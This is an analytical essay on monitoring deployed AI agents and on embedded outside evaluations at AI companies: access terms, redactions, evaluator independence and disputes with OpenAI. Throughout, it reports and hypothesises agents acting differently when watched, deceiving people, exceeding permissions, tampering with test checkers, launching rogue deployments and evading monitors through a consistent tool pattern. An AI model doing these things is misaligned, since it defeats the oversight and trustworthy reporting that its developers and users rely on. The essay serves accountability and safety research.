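A tablet works the same way whether or not anyone is counting its side effects, but an AI agent may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, so a mandatory study could be falsely reassuring. Records of real use largely avoid this problem, though an agent may also change its behavior when it expects someone to read its logs.

A developer could measure how reminding an agent that it is monitored affects its behaviour by monitoring all sessions and mentioning the monitoring in a randomly chosen half. If the agent took forbidden shortcuts in 2% of the sessions without the reminder and 1% of those with it, the reminder would have halved the rate. The experiment would work only for behaviour that occurs often enough to compare rates, and an agent that always assumes someone is watching might behave the same in both halves.

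### What AI makes easier

Doctors have to notice a side effect, suspect the drug and take the time to report it. An agent's software can log every action automatically, so an evaluator can search all sessions for actions that leave a clear trace, instead of waiting for reports. But the logs won't show harm that happens later or elsewhere.

Replaying an incident can also provide stronger evidence of its cause than stopping and restarting a drug in one patient. An evaluator can restore a saved copy of the agent to the moment before it deleted a file and run it 1,000 times. If the agent deletes the file in 40 runs after reading a particular web page, and in none when the evaluator removes the page, the page almost certainly helped to trigger the deletion. Repeating the runs with the agent's previous version would show whether the update made the problem worse.

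Such a replay requires the same model, settings, tools and documents. Even then, it estimates how often the agent would repeat the act and doesn't recreate the original event exactly. The agent may also recognise the replay as a test.

Developers can also compare versions of an agent in real use by randomly assigning sessions to them, as drug trials assign patients. An AI company could do this with a million sessions in a day, but it should first use a sandbox to rule out serious harm.

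### Proposals and objections

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an AI reporting system open to developers and to the companies and people who use their models. It cited the US databases for drugs and vaccines as precedents. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Emerging Technology*, proposed a voluntary national hub, modelled partly on FDA and aviation systems. A voluntary hub could collect useful warnings, but a company with something to hide could choose not to report.

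Making reports mandatory doesn't remove the conflict between using them to learn and using them to punish. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in other industries serve both purposes, because people who fear fines are less willing to volunteer information. They suggest that AI may need a separate system for each. Ansari draws a similar lesson from aviation, which separates reporting from liability and keeps accident investigators independent of both airlines and regulators.

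Dai and colleagues want the public to report problems too, and someone to look for patterns across the reports. They contrast two US systems. The consumer finance bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, whereas the vaccine system looks for side effects that appear unusually often. The second approach would suit a chatbot that gives bad advice, since users can see the advice. It would suit the coding agent less, because a customer may never notice that the agent copied a file.

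Stein and colleagues raise objections that apply to most of these proposals. Prompts contain personal data, usage figures can help competitors, and criminals can learn from detailed incident reports which methods work. Keeping everything confidential also causes harm, as the FDA's hidden device reports showed.

Ansari concludes that no existing system fits AI completely. Drug surveillance is a good model for studying a product as people use it, and a reporting system run by a regulator depends less on the company's honesty. For cloud providers, Ansari considers money laundering rules a closer parallel, since they require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

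Others favour different models. Geoffrey Hinton called in October for an FDA-style approval system, as Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Approval might keep a dangerous agent off the market but, like a drug trial, it couldn't reveal harms too rare to appear in tests. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) suggested that industry and the US administration might soon agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision.

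The FDA's record with medical AI is another reason for caution. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the agency's review of AI devices before sale as stronger than its monitoring afterwards, which relies heavily on reports from makers. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. They propose separate statistical tests for a change in the data and a decline in performance. For the coding agent, the first test might show that customers had begun using it on a new programming language, and the second that it was making more mistakes. The second test requires someone to check a sample of the agent's work, so Dolin and colleagues favour methods that need few checked cases.

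## What access have AI companies promised and given?

In 2025 outside evaluators mostly tested a model through an interface shortly before its release, sometimes for only a few days. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside testers had received early checkpoints of its o3 model and the versions OpenAI was considering for launch. OpenAI says it has supported such tests since GPT-4. The tests of GPT-5 covered hacking, deception, long autonomous tasks and planning laboratory work.

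The companies' written promises committed them to little. In the safety frameworks that Charnock and colleagues quote, Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI provides for them "when available and feasible". Each company decides what is appropriate or feasible, so no outsider could show that it had broken its promise.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes nine assessments from 2025. Six were done in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without help from their developers.

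Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model comes too late to catch some of the worst risks. A misaligned model could start a rogue deployment inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor, long before anyone outside can test the model.

### Agents inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assessed whole companies instead of single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. According to METR, each company provided access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, which is a form of grey-box access. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.

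METR also ran its own tests, including eight open-ended challenges such as hacking METR's infrastructure. It found that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

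METR concluded that a small rogue deployment was plausible, but judged that agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for three weeks also found several previously unknown weaknesses in the company's monitors.

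METR had stronger evidence about what agents could do than about what they had done. It could test abilities itself, but it learned of incidents from public documents, its own tests and what the companies told it privately. If a company's monitors had missed an incident, the company couldn't have told METR about it.

### What "employee-like" means

The July break-in at Hugging Face put pressure on AI companies to let outsiders see more. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him as writing that the evaluators should verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to giving this access without waiting for other companies.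 On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access.

The companies' joint pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, appears to require less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could arguably keep a promise worded that way by letting an outside group query its models for a week before release.

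"Employee-like" is also vague, because a salesperson at an AI company may have no access to training records or monitoring alerts, while the head of its risk team may see both. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, is more specific. It asks for access equivalent to that of "highly privileged employees", meaning the systems, data, tools and offices available to senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments. It also asks for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

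Under that definition, an outsider could check whether the company has kept its promise by listing what its own risk team can open and asking the evaluators which of those things they can't open.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The same is true of the company in every arrangement so far, and this is the main difference from bank supervision, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor after an unwelcome finding.

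### What Anthropic and OpenAI have arranged

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September and began giving METR access in October. It is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI first published the areas it wanted assessors to cover and the principles it wanted them to follow, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). It then named four partners on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

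| Arrangement | Access | Staff and duration | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | Internal tools and systems; company equipment and workspace | Six people; "ongoing" under Amodei's pledge | Risk assessments, which METR publishes | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Anthropic with Accenture | Comparable to an employee's | Led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business; each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years | Tests of models, their alignment and their safeguards | Many details still open in September |
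| OpenAI with Apollo | In the first stage, selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Six people; four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether that would be detectable | Restrictions on talking to staff who aren't pre-approved |
| OpenAI with METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Two assessments, the second agreed only in preliminary form | Misaligned behaviour in that run, then OpenAI's monitors | Other training runs, in the first phase |
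| OpenAI with Transluce | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, selected internal tests, many past transcripts | Staff whom OpenAI approves; six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's alignment tests work | No published results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI with Goodfire | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's platform | Interpretability researchers; publication as the work progresses | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

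METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest of these. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that METR has almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The article also cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

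OpenAI's four projects are narrower but more clearly defined. Apollo will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from OpenAI's announcement:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

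An evaluator needs training records to check the first claim. Suppose that in training, the coding agent is rewarded whenever all the tests pass, and that it sometimes switches off the program that checks its work. If its average reward is 0.9 in the runs where it does this and 0.6 in the others, training is probably teaching it to tamper. An evaluator can make that comparison with the transcripts and rewards, but not by querying the finished model.

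For the third claim, Apollo will also need unflagged runs, which OpenAI has not listed for the first stage.

METR's first project at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.) METR can set its own priorities within the run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. This partly fills the gap that the Hugging Face investigation left on training, but even a thorough search of this run can't show what happened in OpenAI's other runs.

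Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. The non-profit will examine whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a trick instead of doing the task. Transluce will receive at least one internal-only model whose results it can't publish, but its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may therefore learn that a test fails on a model OpenAI's staff use every day, while the public sees results only for released models.

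Goodfire's project is the least like an outside assessment. Its researchers will mainly help OpenAI's staff find and fix problems in training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. This work may make the models safer, but it isn't designed to test a public claim.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta gave METR the same kinds of access as the other two companies for the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR thanked all four for more direct access to non-public information than earlier evaluations had involved. Google and Meta both stayed to the end, which is some evidence that they are willing to give outside evaluators access. But the exercise covered only four weeks and doesn't commit them to another.

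The AI Evaluator Forum's letter links to a September post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as one of the calls from company leaders to embed outside evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support. Later that month, Charnock and colleagues named only the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI as having committed to host such assessments.

xAI has given outsiders at least some access. METR lists it with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have provided access to models and free use of them. This shows that METR could test an xAI model, but not that it could see how xAI's staff use agents or whether anyone monitors them.

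### What METR learned about research at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published two documents about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. They are the best example so far of what an evaluator can learn from deep access.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. METR also received the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

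A year's research takes about 183 days at a speed-up of exactly 2, and about three days longer at 1.97. The public statement therefore described the central estimate accurately, but it suggested a clearer gap than the evidence supported, and a reader with only the public version could not have noticed this.

Access let METR check Anthropic's conclusions about its own models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR cast doubt on another of Anthropic's conclusions, finding it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

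METR had been able to do less with Anthropic's previous risk report. In May METR (2026) reviewed the February report using the document and some non-public material. It found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. For example, Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. By November METR had enough of the company's data to make its own estimate.

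Even so, the data left the size of the speed-up uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain significantly uncertain about it. No log records how long a project would have taken without AI, so both organisations had to infer this from indirect measures. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

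The assessment is also limited to how much agents contribute to research. It doesn't cover whether they misbehave while doing it, and a company could double its research speed even if its agents never misbehaved.

### Two designs for embedded assessments

Most of Charnock's co-authors on the September paper work at GovAI, which researches AI governance. They recommend that embedded assessments cover at least three areas: how the developer monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on those agents and whether the agents can get around them, and whether the models are aligned. They say evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They also say that if evaluators ask for more, the developer should either provide it or give them a specific reason for refusing.

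Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a targeted investigation after any serious incident. They also want one senior employee to be accountable for responding to the findings. Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body, and the developer should publish which recommendations it will adopt.

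Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close on access and, if Anthropic keeps Amodei's pledge, on duration. METR's November reports came three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, well within a quarter, but they covered the pace of research, which is not one of the three areas. METR's earlier test of Anthropic's monitors did fall within the three areas, but it was limited to one person working for three weeks and covered only some of the monitors.

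OpenAI's pilots fit the recommended subjects better. Apollo and METR are due to examine alignment and monitoring, and Transluce will check the company's alignment tests. None of the four projects is mainly about the permissions of internal agents, even though weak restrictions on internet access led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The access also falls short, because OpenAI offers only "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, chosen for each project. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

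The time limits are another weakness. If OpenAI changes how its monitors work a week after Apollo's four months end, Apollo's findings may no longer apply, and Apollo will no longer be there to check. Charnock and colleagues accept repeated, flexible reviews as an interim step, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader follow-up in early 2027. OpenAI also meets the recommendation on escalation for Transluce, which can take a dispute directly to the Safety and Security Committee.

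Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases evaluations on the developer's safety claims and the evidence that would verify or falsify each one. This approach complements wide access, because an evaluator needs both a specific claim and enough access to test it. Without a specific claim, the evaluator may produce a long report that answers no particular question.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research closely follows this approach, as the four claims are nearly the same as those Apollo proposed in October. METR's review of Anthropic's August report also tested specific statements, including whether the models had crossed the early warning threshold. A published list of claims for the rest of METR's work at Anthropic would help outsiders see which questions METR had answered and which it hadn't reached.

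Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Six people working for four months provide 24 person-months, or six for each of Apollo's four claims. That could be enough to examine selected training runs closely, but it is very little for establishing that no model attempted subversion anywhere in the company, unless AI monitors do most of the reading.

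### Does OpenAI's pilot keep Altman's promise?

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and considers all four partners good choices, but argues that it does not meet Altman's commitment of 12 September. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention that commitment. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the pilot satisfies the Accord, but worries that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger commitment.

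Other critics focus on what the assessors can't do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

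These limits matter because problems often come up in conversation before anyone writes a report. If an engineer mentions in a chat that the coding agent's monitor was off over the weekend, but nobody opens an incident file, an evaluator who sees only official records may never learn of the gap. The engineer might tell the evaluator in person, but would probably be less willing if the company had to know about the conversation first.

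OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, called the access deep and said it covers the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

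Ahmad may be right that the access is enough for some of those claims. METR doesn't need access to Slack to find misaligned behaviour in the transcripts of a training run. But the critics are right that the access falls short of the pledge's wording. Altman promised employee-like access, and Transluce writes that what it has received is not comparable.

The lack of standards explains why OpenAI might start small, but not why the pilot excludes particular sources of information. Anthropic also noted in September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that no standards existed, but a month later it gave METR much broader access.

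### Internal agents and customers' agents

Nearly all of this work concerns agents that developers use internally. The *Frontier Risk Report* covered only internal agents. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Charnock and colleagues limit their recommendations to internal use, as do monika_j and Hobbhahn in their proposal for checking monitors.

There are good reasons to start there. Charnock and colleagues argue that these risks are urgent and can appear unexpectedly. They also argue that the pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI have shown outsiders can assess them. Internal agents also leave fewer records outside the company.

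Access to customers' sessions raises a further problem because the records belong partly to people who never agreed to an outside review. Even the AI Evaluator Forum, which asks in its letter for the same access as highly privileged staff, makes an exception for the sensitive data of customers and other third parties. Accenture will draw on its knowledge of how businesses use AI to test Anthropic's models, but testing a model with realistic tasks is different from reading records of what it did for actual customers.

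Some findings about a developer's internal agents also apply to its customers' agents. If METR discovers that a model hides its mistakes during long coding tasks, customers who use the same model should expect the same behavior. Findings about monitors apply less well, because the developer may read the full reasoning of its own agents and block suspicious actions immediately, but have only a delayed or partial view of an agent that runs on a customer's servers.

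Internal sessions are also too few to reveal some rare failures. Suppose the coding agent leaks code once in 100,000 sessions, for staff and customers alike. Suppose also that the developer's staff run 50,000 sessions a month and customers run 10 million. Customers would have about 100 leaks a month, but an embedded evaluator who read all the staff sessions would have a 61% chance of finding none that month.

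## Can findings be believed when the company controls access and publication?

An evaluator with deep access can still leave the public misinformed if the company controls what the evaluator studies and publishes. Suppose an evaluator reads every log of the coding agent and finds that it sent customers' code to outside addresses 40 times. If the company can remove that finding from the report, readers may not learn of it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) considers how to ensure that outsiders' new access to AI companies produces useful results.

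### Companies that leave before publication

In METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, any company could leave silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company before that point, so a company could have read its own results and then decided whether to stay.

Suppose an evaluator studies ten companies. At six of them, the coding agent does something harmful in 1 session per 100,000, and at the other four, in 10 sessions per 100,000. The evaluator measures all ten correctly, but three of the four companies with the higher rate withdraw after reading their results.

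| | Companies | Average number of harmful sessions per 100,000 | Share of companies with the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied | 10 | 4.6 | 40% |
| Published | 7 | 2.3 | 14% |

Every published report is accurate, but the companies look half as dangerous as they are. Readers can't correct for this unless they know that three companies left.

Medical research had the same problem with unpublished drug trials. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling the first patient, which makes a missing result easier to notice. An AI evaluator could likewise name the participants at the start, or at least state how many dropped out.

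METR offered the silent exit to protect its working relationships with the companies, some of which might not have joined without it. That is a reasonable concession for a first attempt. The silent exit will matter less if METR repeats the exercise, because readers will notice if one of the original four companies is missing.

### Choosing what the evaluator studies

A company can also narrow an assessment without withdrawing from it. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that the company had intended to give. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Chen also accused Apollo of trying to influence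 decisions while the two sides were still negotiating.

Chen's word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI had announced that Apollo would work in two stages and had promised only "selected" models and checkpoints for the first stage, so it may still intend to widen access. But Apollo has only four months, and records are much less useful if they arrive in the last week. Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell below its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

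The safety group Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims Apollo is meant to test. If Meinke's description is accurate, Nightingale is right about most of those claims. Evidence from a single part of one model's training could refute the claim that training never rewarded subversion, but it couldn't confirm that claim for other models. It also wouldn't provide any information about whether models had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.

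Who picks the part that the evaluator examines also matters. Suppose a company has carried out 20 training runs, and two of them rewarded the coding agent for switching off the program that checks its work. If the company knows which two, it can offer one of the other 18. An evaluator who draws one run at random has a 10% chance of getting a bad one, and drawing five raises the chance of getting at least one to 45%. Even an honest company may choose badly, because it may offer the run it understands best, which is probably also the one it has cleaned up most thoroughly.

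The type of assessment can also limit what outsiders can establish. OpenAI lists both independent tests of its models and methodology reviews, in which outsiders assess how the company evaluates and interprets risk. A methodology reviewer might correctly conclude that OpenAI designed a test of its monitors well without ever running the test.

Outsiders know about the dispute because Apollo Research kept the right to talk about it. Under what Apollo calls "meta-transparency," it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, including questions it couldn't assess. Apollo describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. Without that right, Apollo might have had to choose between abandoning the project and publishing a narrow report that readers would take for a broad one.

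### What the company can remove

None of the three evaluators below needs the company's approval for its conclusions, but all accept some limits on the evidence they can publish.

| | METR's 2026 pilot | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can keep out | Any non-public information about itself | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
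| What the evaluator can tell readers | Whether it redacted anything highly relevant to its conclusions | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

A redaction can make a true statement misleading. Suppose an evaluator stages 60 code thefts to test a coding agent's monitor, and the monitor misses nine. All nine used the same file-transfer tool, and the monitor caught every theft that didn't. The company asks the evaluator to remove the tool's name and any mention of the pattern, because a thief could exploit it. The report then gives only the miss rate of 15%, which is correct, but an agent that always used that tool might never be caught. The company's security concern is real, so the best remedy is probably to state in the report that the misses followed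 a pattern and give the details to someone outside the company's management.

In METR's pilot, the companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval.

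But METR also says it held back. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, as many careful authors would. It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss, because a business choosing between two companies' agents can't learn from the report whose monitors are worse.

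Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, even if they would reveal no technical secret. The board committee receives the full findings and can act on them, but that doesn't give outsiders any more reason to believe a statement about OpenAI's internal agents.

The right to report refusals partly makes up for these limits. If Transluce reports that OpenAI declined its request for a particular model's transcripts, readers know what was withheld and can ask OpenAI to explain. Unless OpenAI gives reasons, though, they can't tell whether the transcripts contained something embarrassing or nothing of concern.

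### What employees may tell an evaluator

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to terms Mowshowitz quotes.

Suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that the coding agent's monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds, without using the engineer's words. Checking the records is good practice anyway, because the engineer may have misremembered. The rule becomes a problem when no record exists, for example because the fault that stopped the monitor also stopped its log. Apollo then depends on OpenAI to confirm a fact that embarrasses OpenAI.

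Employees also have to be willing to talk. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, who had allegedly passed confidential material to an outside AI safety group. They were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all three had been involved in investigating the break-in at Hugging Face.

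In an open letter on 8 October, the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. They wrote that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that, until the week before, had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI". They addressed the letter to several of the company's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They also accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

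OpenAI answered the next day that the three researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the company based the dismissals on an investigation and denied any link to raising safety concerns.

Neither account makes clear what the researchers shared or whether they had permission. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in stopping employees from deciding on their own which secrets to share, even with a trustworthy organisation. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. An engineer who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong, if anything, can't be sure that it's safe to answer Apollo frankly.

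OpenAI could reduce that fear without conceding anything about the case. It could publish a rule on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator and promise not to punish anyone who follows it. The Safety and Security Committee could also review the evidence and announce whether it agrees with the dismissals. Its conclusion would be more credible than another statement from management, but less credible than a review by someone with no role at OpenAI.

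### Who pays, and who gets in

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. Transluce also disclosed that OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team and may screen them for security concerns, confidentiality concerns and conflicts of interest.

Some screening is necessary because the evaluators will see some of the industry's most valuable secrets. But a company could use the same power to keep out a former employee who knows where its monitors are weak. An evaluator could guard against this by publishing how many people the company rejected and on which permitted grounds.

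An evaluator that refuses a company's fees can still depend on it in other ways. METR relied on free credits during the Hugging Face investigation, and Accenture, which plans to invest alongside Anthropic, has much more to lose from a falling-out. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, which is some evidence of independence, but an assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms.

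People also move between evaluators and AI companies. In 2025 Korbak worked at UK AISI and Balesni at Apollo Research, and both later joined OpenAI. Such moves bring expertise to both sides, but an evaluator may be judging former colleagues or a future employer.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for being accurate.

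Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Non-profits such as METR and Transluce have less to gain from pleasing a client than auditors who compete for fees. But AI companies choose their evaluators, and nobody routinely sends a second team to repeat the work.

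### The dispute over independence

Gyges doubts that METR is a meaningful check on Anthropic, because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. A reader who commented on METR's account of its pilot wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

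METR concedes much of this. It wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that METR's need for good relationships had affected both the design and smaller decisions. It still stands by its conclusions. It regards the pilot as a step towards a method that others can repeat, and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

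METR's record partly supports its defence. It has published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed, including criticism of the company's February risk report, and a mouthpiece for the company wouldn't have done that. But readers can't know what other criticisms METR might have made if it had no relationship with Anthropic to protect.

The company's influence over an assessment nearly always pushes towards a better result, which is a reason to treat favourable and unfavourable findings differently. If METR reports that a monitor failed, even though the company controlled access and publication, readers can be fairly confident that it did. They need to know much more about what the company chose, approved and removed before they can believe a report that the monitor worked.

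Gyges's point about revocation is harder to answer. An evaluator with the right to speak can make dismissal harder for the company by announcing it, as Apollo did when it objected to its narrower scope. This protects better against an open break than against gradual pressure, such as slower replies to requests or a hint that next year's access is uncertain. Evaluators have no complete defence against such pressure while access is voluntary.

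*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a different objection, which would apply even to a perfectly independent evaluator. Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. She thinks nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgments whose basis is hidden.

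Her argument explains why the same redaction can weaken some findings much more than others. If an evaluator counts how many of 10 million runs contacted a forbidden address, readers who trust the evaluator to count can accept the number without seeing the logs. But if an evaluator judges that a model's motives are benign, other experts need to see the transcripts, because they might read them differently. Most of the questions that embedded evaluators now face depend more on judgment like this than on counting. METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research also depended on judgment, and readers can't see much of the best evidence behind it.

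Apollo Research describes its claim-based principles as a minimal starting point that builds on auditing in other high-stakes industries. They meet part of Cotra's objection, because a company can write down a precise claim today even if nobody yet agrees on the best way to test it. But a precise claim doesn't make the evidence public, so it reduces the need for trust only if the evaluator can also publish enough for others to check its reasoning.

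The dispute also affects policy. According to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight of its models on the grounds that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity, and has pointed to outside organisations such as Apollo as the alternative. That argument holds only if those organisations get adequate access. Outsiders also need to know whether companies act on findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) analyses companies' responses using public evidence, which can't reveal problems that a company fixed or ignored in private.

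### AEF-1 and the assurance levels

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, could help readers judge these arrangements. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, access and transparency about how it worked. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions at OpenAI.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

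| Level | What the audit involves | How far it depends on the company's honesty |
|---|---|---|
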